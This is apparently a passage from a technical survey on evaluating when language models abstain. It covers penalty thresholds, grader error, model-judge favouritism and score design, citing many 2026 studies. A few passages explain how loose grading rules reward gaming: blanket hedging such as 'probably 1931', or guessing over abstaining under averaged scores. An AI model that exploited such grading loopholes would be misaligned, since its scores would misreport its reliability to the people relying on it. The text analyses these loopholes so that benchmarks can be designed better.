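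One study measured calibration only on substantive answers. Compared with its earlier method, which had included abstentions, this lowered one model's calibration score by 0.225 and raised Claude 5 Sonnet's by 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change avoids mixing two meanings of confidence, but the score no longer measures whether the model was right to decline. RefusalBench instead had the model rate its confidence in its response, whether it answered or declined. That rating has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure how good a withheld answer would have been. A test could cover both by having the model estimate separately how likely the passages are to contain an answer and how likely its best answer is to be supported.

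### When frequent abstention is justified

A high abstention rate may reflect a search that often fails. If the passages answer only 40 of 100 questions, a model that reads them perfectly will decline the other 60. A score that penalised low coverage would then penalise correct abstentions, so evaluators should compare coverage with the share of questions that the passages can answer.

Frequent abstention is also reasonable when errors are expensive and the model can't tell its safe answers from its risky ones.

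Rarely abstaining on questions without passages is weak evidence that a model will rarely abstain on questions with them. A quarter of the questions in Şenol and colleagues' benchmark came with a document, and the rest concerned invented entities, events after the models' training or obscure facts. On a combined score for restraint and calibration, Nova Pro ranked tenth of 14 models on invented entities but first on documents with a missing value. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on the documents. The researchers found no clear correlation between scores on the two kinds of question, although 14 models are too few to rule one out. A model that always abstained would have scored perfectly on both of their measures of restraint.

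When the test doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers, a high abstention rate alone can't show that a model is evasive. The tester can also require the model to answer the answerable questions it declined, and report how often those answers are right and supported. If 66 percent are, they would have been useful to someone who needs answers to be right only half the time, but not to someone who needs 90 percent reliability.

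## Whether abstention follows the stated penalty

When a test states the penalty for an error, evaluators can raise the penalty and ask the same questions again. Suppose a model has fixed beliefs, meaning that its estimate of being right on each question doesn't depend on the penalty. Suppose also that it answers only when that estimate exceeds the correctness threshold t, which rises with the penalty. Then it won't answer any question at a higher threshold that it declined at a lower one, so the number of questions it answers can't increase.

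The second condition is stricter because reversals on different questions can cancel out. A model that answers questions 1 to 50 at t = 0.5 and questions 51 to 100 at t = 0.9 has 50 percent coverage both times, but at 0.9 it answers 50 questions that it declined at 0.5.

Passing this monotonicity test is necessary for following the threshold, but not sufficient. A model also passes if it always answers, always declines, or answers whenever its confidence is above 60 percent, regardless of the prompt. So does a model that declines the longest questions first, even if length is unrelated to its chance of being right. A model might fail because the stated threshold changes its estimate of its own chances, or because a small change to the prompt tips a close decision.

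### Twelve small open models

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) ran the test on 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The three checkpoints for each model were the version trained on example responses, the version then trained on preferences between responses, and the final release. The test used 1,000 short questions without passages, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

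The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, in which an abstention earns t points and a correct answer 1. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

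Adding the line that states the rule raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of t = 0.75, but the number in the rule made almost no difference. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the error penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention was already at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise. However, it didn't rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line. Other changes of wording had larger effects. At t = 0.75, abstention was 9 percent when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, and 35 percent when a paraphrase listed the points for each outcome. Abstention was 55 percent when the prompt gave no threshold and simply told the model to say "I don't know" when it did not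 know.

Moon then compared each question's decisions across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the added line. In the final OLMo 3, the decisions on 40.1 percent of questions were inconsistent with any fixed beliefs. The rates were 30 and 37 percent for the other two OLMo 3 checkpoints, and 1.4 to 8.6 percent for the remaining nine. A model that rarely abstains has few chances to fail this test, so the rates should be compared with those from random abstention. Abstaining at random on 70 percent of questions at each threshold, roughly the final OLMo 3's rate, would produce failures on about 71 percent of them. Abstaining on 5 percent, roughly Tulu 3's rate, would produce failures on 18 percent. Both models failed less often than random abstention would, but the final OLMo 3 still failed often.

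With the added line, the failure rate was at most 7.6 percent. The final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, as a model would if it assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50 percent chance of being right. Its forced answers to those questions were right 32 percent of the time, so such estimates would be reasonable on average but would not identify the questions the model could answer.

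### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being correct, or because it doesn't compare its estimate with the threshold. To test the second possibility, Moon supplied the estimate. On 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own earlier answer, gave a probability between 20 and 95 percent that the answer was correct, repeated the rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain.

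At a stated probability of 60 to 85 percent, the model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. Moon measured how much the tendency to give the answer fell between those thresholds, then subtracted any fall at probabilities where the right decision is the same at both. A model would score 1 if it followed the rule exactly and 0 if it ignored the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

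A model that switched between withholding and giving an answer at exactly the right stated probabilities could still score only 0.22 on this measure if it switched gradually. But the switching points were also wrong. The final OLMo 3 was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at a stated probability of 55 percent when t = 0.5, and at 68 percent when t = 0.9. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because their own assessment of the answer affected the decision about as much as the stated probability did.

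The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one. Among the other models Moon tried, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with real questions. But when it had to judge its own chances of being correct, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. Being able to use a supplied probability was therefore not enough.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

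A program can make the comparison instead. In Moon's version, the model first answers without the option to abstain. In a new conversation, the same model judges whether that answer is true, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to "True". This raw score is not a reliable probability that the answer is correct, so Moon used questions with known answers to fit a curve from the score to the share of answers that were right. The program shows an answer only if its recalibrated score exceeds the threshold t, so coverage can't rise as t increases.

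The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Scores are points per question under the error penalty L.

| t | Coverage with the line | Coverage with the external threshold | Score with the line | Score with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

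The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was within the margin of error. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those selected using the recalibrated score were not clearly more accurate than those the models selected themselves. The gain at 0.5 therefore probably came from answering more questions.

In that comparison, the curve came from the same mix of questions as the test. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program answered 29 percent of the questions and lost an average of 0.26 points per question. That implies that only about half of its answers were right, although it had estimated that each had a more than 75 percent chance of being right. The same score corresponded to a lower chance of being right on obscure questions than on trivia questions. A threshold fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA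 but still beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5.

Recalibration doesn't need many labelled questions if they resemble the test questions. For the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a curve fitted on 100 labelled TriviaQA questions scored below always abstaining, but one fitted on 200 scored slightly above it.

### Larger models and other prompts

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Three other studies from 2026 also varied the stakes on questions without passages, with mixed results.

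*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty. Its test, RiskEval, used penalties of up to 100 points on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99 percent, but the models still answered nearly everything on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 or more on that set, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched those implied by its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Replacing answers with abstentions afterwards, wherever stated confidence was below the threshold, improved all ten models' scores, but they all still scored lower than if they had always abstained.

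The RiskEval prompt told models to provide their "best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer rather than abstain. A second version that told them to abstain if they were not confident enough made little difference.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers. They told GPT-4o to abstain by choosing a fifth option if its confidence was below a stated threshold. Abstention clearly rose with the threshold, but the model abstained too readily. At a stated threshold of 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, measured beforehand, was 80 percent. Moon notes that it declined 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent. It should have answered all of them, because even a blind guess among four answers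 is right 25 percent of the time.

The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. This shows that some wording can make the model respond to the threshold, but not that a wording chosen in advance would.

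The researchers also changed Gemma's internal activity directly. Adding a pattern associated with low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it to 7 percent. This is good evidence that abstention depends on something inside the model that resembles confidence. But the researchers built the pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with cases where it didn't, so the pattern may partly represent the inclination to answer rather than confidence.

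Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the points for each outcome separately. If a correct answer earns a points, an error loses b and an abstention earns g, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (g + b)/(a + b). They then asked GPT-5 mini for a forced answer to each PopQA question it had declined:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
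|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but it had no visible effect. Raising the credit for abstaining did have an effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of its correct answers when abstaining was worth 40 times as much. This doesn't contradict Moon's result, although it may seem to because t in Kalai and colleagues' wording is also a credit for abstaining. Moon's explanation is that offering any credit matters more than its size, and the credit in the last row is far larger than any that Moon stated.

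The reply format mattered here too. When the prompt gave the payoffs in the first row and some general principles about honesty, also asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 25 to 56 percent. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70 percent and Llama 3 8B 0.2 percent.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since in three model families the larger model responded more to the probabilities Moon supplied. Size can't explain all of it, because several models that ignored the penalties in RiskEval are much larger than Moon's. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, told the model to rate its confidence first and offered abstention as a numbered option. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model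 had to work out the threshold. Because the studies differ in several ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon trained the final OLMo 3 on examples in which it answered if its recalibrated score exceeded the stated threshold and otherwise said "I don't know". One version trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later one on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows their coverage beside that of the external threshold they were meant to imitate:

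| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The first version failed the test because it answered more questions at 0.5 than at 0.3. Its training examples may not have made clear how the threshold works, since only 3 percent of those at 0.9 called for an answer. The second version had reversals on 0.1 percent of questions, compared with 14.6 percent for the first. It came from a single training run with 50 percent more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

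Even the second version didn't follow the rule precisely. At thresholds absent from its training, its decisions matched those of the external threshold no better than those for a neighbouring threshold. Its decisions also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at t = 0.75 raised its coverage from about 6 to 93 percent on the questions used for that comparison.

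In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own responses instead of giving it examples to copy. A correct answer earned 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, the usual error penalty on another scale. They trained four variants of Qwen3-14B at thresholds (t) of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested them on 2,000 TriviaQA questions at 0.65 and 0.85.

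Training cut coverage from 79 percent to between 28 and 46 percent, and the share of answers that were wrong from 43 percent to between 22 and 31 percent. But it hardly taught the model to follow the stated threshold. Raising the stated threshold t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in one variant, and by 2.2 points in another whose reward always used 0.75, whatever the prompt stated. The differences in score between the variants were inconclusive.

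The training method may explain the weak response to the threshold t. It compares the reward for each output with the average for other outputs to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher t lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels out the change. The threshold therefore affects learning only when the outputs include both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues did not test this explanation.

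A separate checker did better than an external threshold on the original model's own judgement. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of its answers to predict which were right, recalibrated the predictions and showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right exceeded t. This raised TriviaQA coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. The three checkers took 1.9 hours to train, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs.

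The checker also beat the simpler threshold on NQ-Open (Natural Questions without passages), but it scored −0.012 there, worse than always abstaining. Strict matching with the reference answers may account for part of the loss. One annotator, starting from labels suggested by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses from the two tests and found 40 correct answers that the matching had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to 0 to tell whether the checker helped.

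### What to report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, how its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. The abstention rate should come with the exact prompt, because one line can change the rate substantially. To show how decisions change with the threshold, an evaluator can report coverage at each threshold and the share of questions that the model answered after declining them at a lower one. Asking again at the same threshold with trivial wording changes would show how many such reversals to expect from instability alone. To judge which questions the model chooses to answer, the evaluator can compare its accuracy with the accuracy obtained when another confidence measure selects the same number of questions.

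A good score doesn't show that a model adjusts its abstention to the stated penalty. OLMo 2 32B chose its answers well enough to score 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75, well above always abstaining, but its abstention rate barely changed between t = 0.5 (40 percent) and t = 0.9 (37 percent).

### The same test with supplied passages

All these experiments used questions without passages, so they measure whether a threshold affects answers from memory. In a test with passages, the prompt must state that an unsupported answer counts as an error, so that the threshold applies to whether the passages support the answer.

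The tester would give the model the same question and passages, in the same order, at every threshold. Suppose the model estimates its chance of giving a supported answer as follows:

| Question and passage | Chance of a supported answer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Orrin Bridge open? The passage gives the year. | 98% | answer | answer | answer |
| Who designed it? "Lund and Brandt designed the Tessel and Orrin bridges respectively." | 80% | answer | answer | decline |
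| Who designed it? The passage names only the Tessel Bridge's designer. | 2% | decline | decline | decline |

Only the second question shows whether the model responds to the threshold. If a test contained only passages that clearly give or clearly omit the answer, a model that followed the rule perfectly would abstain at the same rate at all three thresholds. The test therefore needs many questions of intermediate difficulty, such as those with ambiguous wording or facts spread over several passages.

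A tester could check whether the model can apply the threshold by showing it a candidate answer with its citation and stating the probability that the passages support the answer. A program outside the model could also apply a threshold, using an entailment grader's score recalibrated on passages that people have labelled. A threshold fitted on encyclopedia articles would need checking again before use on contracts, because the same score might correspond to a different chance of support.

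## How grading errors change the score

The formulas so far assume that the grader labels every response correctly. In practice, a grader makes up to three judgements in order: whether the response answers or abstains, whether an answer is correct, and whether the supplied passages support it. Any of these can be wrong, and an early mistake affects the later judgements. For example, if a grader mistakes "probably 1931" for an abstention, it doesn't check whether the year is correct.

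### How accurate a grader has to be

Suppose a grader marks correct answers wrong at rate a and wrong answers correct at rate b. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the grader marks it correct with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. Answering pays when this exceeds the correctness threshold t. As long as a + b is below 1, that means

p > (t − b)/(1 − a − b).

With a perfect grader, this reduces to p > t. Even small errors can move it a long way:

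| Grader | t = 0.5 (L = 1) | t = 0.75 (L = 3) | t = 0.9 (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, b = 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| a = 0.10, b = 0.02 | 0.545 | 0.830 | 1.0 |
| a = 0.02, b = 0.10 | 0.455 | 0.739 | 0.909 |

In the middle row, no answer is worth giving at t = 0.9. Even a model that is certain and right has only a 90 percent chance of getting the mark, so its expected score is no higher than if it abstained. In general, answering is never better than abstaining if a is at least 1/(1 + L). The threshold rises above t whenever aL is greater than b, so at L = 9 wrongly rejecting correct answers matters nine times as much as wrongly accepting false ones.

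Grading errors also lower the scores. If each wrong answer loses L = 9 points, a model that is right on 95 percent of its answers should earn 0.50 points per answer. A grader with 5 percent errors in each direction marks only 90.5 percent of the answers correct, and the score falls to 0.05. At L = 1, the same errors lower the score only from 0.90 to 0.81. A benchmark with a high penalty therefore needs a very accurate grader. If the benchmark also deducts L points for true but unsupported answers, the same formula applies to errors in judging support.

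### Abstentions, hedges and guesses

When a grader mistakes an abstention for a wrong answer, the model loses L points. If this happens to 5 percent of abstentions and L = 9, the model loses an average of 0.45 points per abstention. If the grader makes no other errors, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 85.5 percent, instead of 90 percent.

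The simplest way to detect abstentions is to look for a fixed word. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. They counted a reply as an abstention only if it contained that word or a separate signal from inside the model indicated that it should abstain. The text rule is free to run and always gives the same result, but it counts "the passages do not say" as an answer, so it partly measures whether the model uses the required word.

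A longer list of phrases can still misclassify replies. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used 52 phrases to recognise replies that express uncertainty or missing information. The list misses the abstention "The passages do not say", but its phrase "there is no" matches the answer "There is no toll, and the bridge opened in 1931". They used the list, together with one for safety refusals, only to sort replies already counted as abstentions, and this sorting agreed with people's judgements 96 percent of the time.

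Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect abstentions, recording separately whether each reply expressed an inability to answer and whether it attempted an answer. Their main experiment altered models' internal activity to make them abstain on answerable questions, and only one of its three question sets came with passages. Qwen 3.5 expressed an inability to answer in 88 percent of its replies. In 60 percent of all replies it also gave an answer, usually by rejecting the question's premise and then replying "no one" or "none". With a single label, its abstention rate could be 28 or 88 percent, depending on how the grader treated these mixed replies.

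In a check of 200 replies, people agreed with GPT-4o mini's abstention labels 89 percent of the time. People labelled 46 percent of the replies as abstentions, and the model labelled 44 percent. Together, these figures imply that the model missed about 13 of 92 abstentions and wrongly reported about 9. The overall rates were close only because these errors nearly cancelled. Replies from altered models may be harder to label than ordinary ones, but missing one abstention in seven would substantially lower the score under a high penalty.

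Suppose a grader gives the hedged answer "probably 1931" full credit if the year is right but treats it as an abstention if the year is wrong. The expected score is then p, which is never negative, so a model should put "probably" in front of every answer. To prevent this, the grader has to decide whether a reply is an answer or an abstention before checking whether it is correct. "Probably 1931" should count as an answer because it commits to one year. To reward well-judged hedging, a test can ask for a numerical confidence and score that.

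The same applies to "The passages do not say, but my guess is Karl Brandt". If a grader counts this as an abstention with a labelled addition, it must do so whether or not the guess is right. Even if the grader records abstentions and attempted answers separately, this reply gets the same labels as one that gives the bridge's opening year but declines to name the designer. Questions with several parts therefore still need a label for each part.

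### Correct or wrong

Luo and colleagues also used a fixed rule for correctness. The scorer ignores punctuation, articles and capitalization, and accepts a reply that contains the reference answer or has a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.5 with it. Because the rule compares only words, wrong answers can pass. If the reference is "15 March 1931", the reply "15 March 1932" shares two of three words and passes with an F1 of 0.67. "Ada Brandt" passes for "Karl Brandt", and "1931 or 1932" passes for "1931". The scorer also rejects correct paraphrases that share too few words with the reference.

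The errors of such a scorer are easy to reproduce, and anyone can look for them in the published replies. These errors affect some models more than others, because a longer reply has more chances to contain the reference answer. The released code also includes a stricter scorer that recognises 11 patterns of abstention and can set aside replies with an F1 between 0.2 and 0.5 for a second look.

Model graders can recognise paraphrases, but they make their own errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) changed one fact in the passages for each of 300 GaRAGe questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from the altered text. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. On the 275 questions whose alterations passed all checks, they caught 83 percent of the answers that repeated the planted error,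 which corresponds to b = 0.17. If the grader never rejected a correct answer, answering at L = 1 would have a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence was above 40 percent, instead of 50.

The judges also reported a factual error in 35 percent of the refusals that had avoided the planted error. The models had declined because the altered passages seemed insufficient or inconsistent, but the judges saw the original passages, which contained the answer. A grader that checks for factual errors without first identifying abstentions can therefore penalise a model for declining.

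GPT-4.1 was similarly lenient when judging completeness at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards institute NIST compares systems on shared tasks. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) scored 20 systems by how many essential facts their answers contained. NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 separately judged which facts from the same list each answer included. All 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 judged them. The top two rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and from 0.37 to 0.50, which reversed their order.

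### Whether people and models agree on support

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the larger published comparison of support judgements. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. The study covered 45 systems but checked only the first passage each sentence cited, so a sentence that needed two passages could not count as fully supported.

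When the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed on 56 percent of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. Agreement varied widely by label:

| Assessor's label | Share of all pairs | GPT-4o gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 74% |
| Partial support | 25% | 49% |
| No support | 35% | 40% |

GPT-4o graded more generously than the assessors, with an average label of 0.64 against their 0.53 when partial support earns half a point. If a test accepted only full support and the assessors were always right, GPT-4o would reject about 25.5 percent of fully supported sentences and accept about 27 percent of the others. With those error rates, no answer would be worth giving at L = 3.

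But the assessors were not always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 disputed pairs. Among the pairs from the first set of labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original assessor 31 percent. Some assessors overlooked text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that two singers were 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or marked "partial support" when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. One extra judge cannot settle which labels were right, but the result shows that a single person's label is a poor standard for measuring a grader.

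In a second set of 4,165 pairs, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Part of that increase may come from assessors accepting the label they saw, so a benchmark should measure agreement with assessors who have not seen GPT-4o's label.

People and GPT-4o agreed much more on how to rank whole systems. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Random errors largely cancel over many sentences, and a grader that scores every system too high by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. In the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B also ranked systems much as the assessors did but often differed from them on individual requests. Agreement also depends on the task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive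 RAG Systems* (2026), on tools that help readers judge the news, reports a τ of 0.872 for grading reports but only 0.678 for grading suggested questions.

When a test penalizes errors, a grader must do more than rank systems correctly. A grader that is equally lenient with every system can preserve their order under one penalty but still give them all positive scores when the correct scores are negative.

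Deciding whether the passages support any answer at all is harder for some graders. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, tested reward models, which score responses and often guide the training of other models. For each question, the reward model had to give the better of two responses the higher score:

| Reward models | Prefer an answer when the passages contain one | Prefer a refusal when they do not |
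|---|---|---|
| Four trained on general preferences | 79–93% | 8–31% |
| Four RAGferee models | 92–93% | 66–83% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | 50% |

The general reward models nearly always favoured an answer, whether or not the passages contained one, so as graders they would penalise most warranted abstentions. Coman and colleagues trained their own models on only 4,000 pairs of responses, about a tenth of them for unanswerable questions. When they left out the passages during training, overall accuracy fell from 70–75 percent to 52–57 percent, so the response pairs alone were not enough. Some of their training labels may also be wrong, because they called a question unanswerable if any passage that contributed to the reference answer was missing, although the remaining passages might still have been enough to answer it.

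### Graders from the same family

A model grader may favour its own answers because their style is familiar or because they are better, and comparing average scores cannot show which. With a penalty of L points per error, even slight favouritism matters, because each wrong answer the grader accepts adds 1 + L points to the score. If a model gives 20 wrong answers and its own grader accepts one more of them than another grader would, the model gains 5 points at L = 4.

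Selvam and Ghosh avoided the problem by comparing all three judges on the same answers. On average, a judge caught planted errors in its own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did (95 percent interval −2.7 to +1.7), which is good evidence against a large general bias on this task. The individual judges differed, however. Gemini caught errors in its own answers 6 points more often than the others did, while GPT and Grok were estimated to catch errors in their own answers less often than the others did.

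Judges also reported errors 4.3 points less often in their own models' answers when those answers had avoided the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh do not count this as favouritism, because the label recorded only the planted error while the judges were looking for any error. But people reviewed 25 of the error reports that appeared false under this label and found none that was clearly false. If the other judges were reporting real errors, a judge that reported fewer in its own model's answers may have been too lenient, so the gap could still reflect favouritism.

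A panel from several families limits the influence of any one model's favouritism. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges in their commercial comparison. How much a panel improves accuracy depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10 percent of answers, in both directions, and the majority decides:

| Judges | Error rate of the verdict | Confidence needed to answer at t = 0.9 |
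|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 1.0 |
| Three, half of each judge's errors common to all | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Three, with independent errors | 2.8% | 0.92 |

Real judges do share errors. On TREC pairs from the first set of labels where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Using only pairs on which those two disagreed exaggerates the contrast, but a person who re-judged the same pairs reached a κ of only 0.29 with GPT-4o.

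Agreement within a panel of judges is weak evidence that the panel is right. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) selected GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 partly because their scores followed the average of all the candidate judges. The three were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but selecting judges this way can exclude one that is right when most are wrong. A panel also may not beat its best member. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a jury of models scored 0.54 for judging whether answers were grounded in their sources, while Claude 3.7 alone scored 0.56, though the difference was within the reported variation.

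A panel of judges cannot correct a bad rule either. If the instructions count "probably 1931" as an abstention, three careful judges will make the same mistake. There is also a risk of circularity when the system under test relies on the model that will grade it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites evidence that an automatic relevance judge called UMBRELA stops being reliable in that situation.

### What a benchmark should publish

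At least two people should label each response in a sample, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample needs enough of each kind of response. If a model rarely abstains, a random sample of 200 responses might include only ten abstentions, too few to estimate how often the grader misses them.

Publishing agreement separately for each label lets readers estimate a and b and correct the score. If the grader marks a share m of answers correct, the true share is (m − b)/(1 − a − b). For the model above, with 90.5 percent marked correct and 5 percent errors in each direction, this gives the true share, 95 percent. The correction requires accurate error rates. If a could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 92 to 98 percent, and the score at L = 9 from 0.19 to 0.83. Estimating a even that precisely takes about 200 answers that people have labelled correct.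 The correction also does not change the incentive for a model trained on the uncorrected marks.

Using a second grader from another model family shows which results depend on the choice of grader. The benchmark should publish the full scores from both graders, because a change of grader may alter the scores but not the ranking, as in the TREC support judgements, or may reorder the top systems, as happened when GPT-4.1 replaced the assessors.

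Confidence intervals matter more as the penalty rises, because a single answer can change the total by 1 + L points. For 1,000 independent answers of which 95 percent are right, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.014 points per answer at L = 0 and ±0.14 at L = 9. Responses or verdicts on the same question are not independent, so Selvam and Ghosh computed their intervals by resampling whole questions, together with all their answers and verdicts. These intervals account for chance in which questions the test includes, but not for a grader's consistent bias. Detecting that bias requires the human labels.

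## Combining the parts into one score and training models on it

Answers, support, citations and abstentions each have their own measures, but a leaderboard or a training run usually needs a single number. The rule for combining the measures determines which failures a model can offset by scoring well on the others.

### Averages, gates and payoffs

A weighted average gives each part a fixed weight. A sequence of gates checks the parts in order, and a response that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. A payoff score assigns points to each outcome, with negative points for harmful outcomes, so the best response is the one with the highest expected total.

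In the bridge example, the average gives one-third of the weight each to the decision to answer or abstain, the citation F1, and whether the answer is correct and supported by the supplied passages. The gates use the same weights in the same order, but scoring stops if the decision is wrong or the cited passages don't support the statement. A correct abstention gets full marks under both, since there is nothing more to check. The payoff score gives 1 for a correct and supported answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a false or unsupported answer. It also deducts 0.1 for a useless extra citation, or 0.5 if the citations don't support the statement at all.

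| Response | Question | Average | Gates | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931 [1]" | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "1931 [1][2]" | A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| "1931 [2]" | A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| "1934 [2]", the other bridge's year | A | 0.33 | 0.33 | −4.5 |
| "the passages do not say" | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Karl Brandt [2]" | B | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| "Ada Lund [2]" | B | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| "the passages do not say" | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

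The average gives "1931 [2]" two-thirds of the marks even though it cites a passage about the wrong bridge, and the gates halve that score. But both methods rank the false answer "1934 [2]" above an abstention, because they give credit for correctly attempting the question. A model that is sure the passages contain the answer, but can't work out what it is, therefore scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

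Suppose instead that a model is unsure whether the passages contain the answer, but would answer correctly if they did. Under the average and the gates, it should answer whenever the chance that they contain the answer is above 50 percent, however much harm an error would do. Under the payoff score, an unsupported answer with a citation loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only if that chance is above 82 percent.

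The payoff score gives 0 to both correct and false abstentions, so the total doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. Reports should include the false and missed abstention rates alongside it.

### How the Trust-Score works

The best-known average for this task is Song and colleagues' Trust-Score, the mean of three parts, each between 0 and 1.

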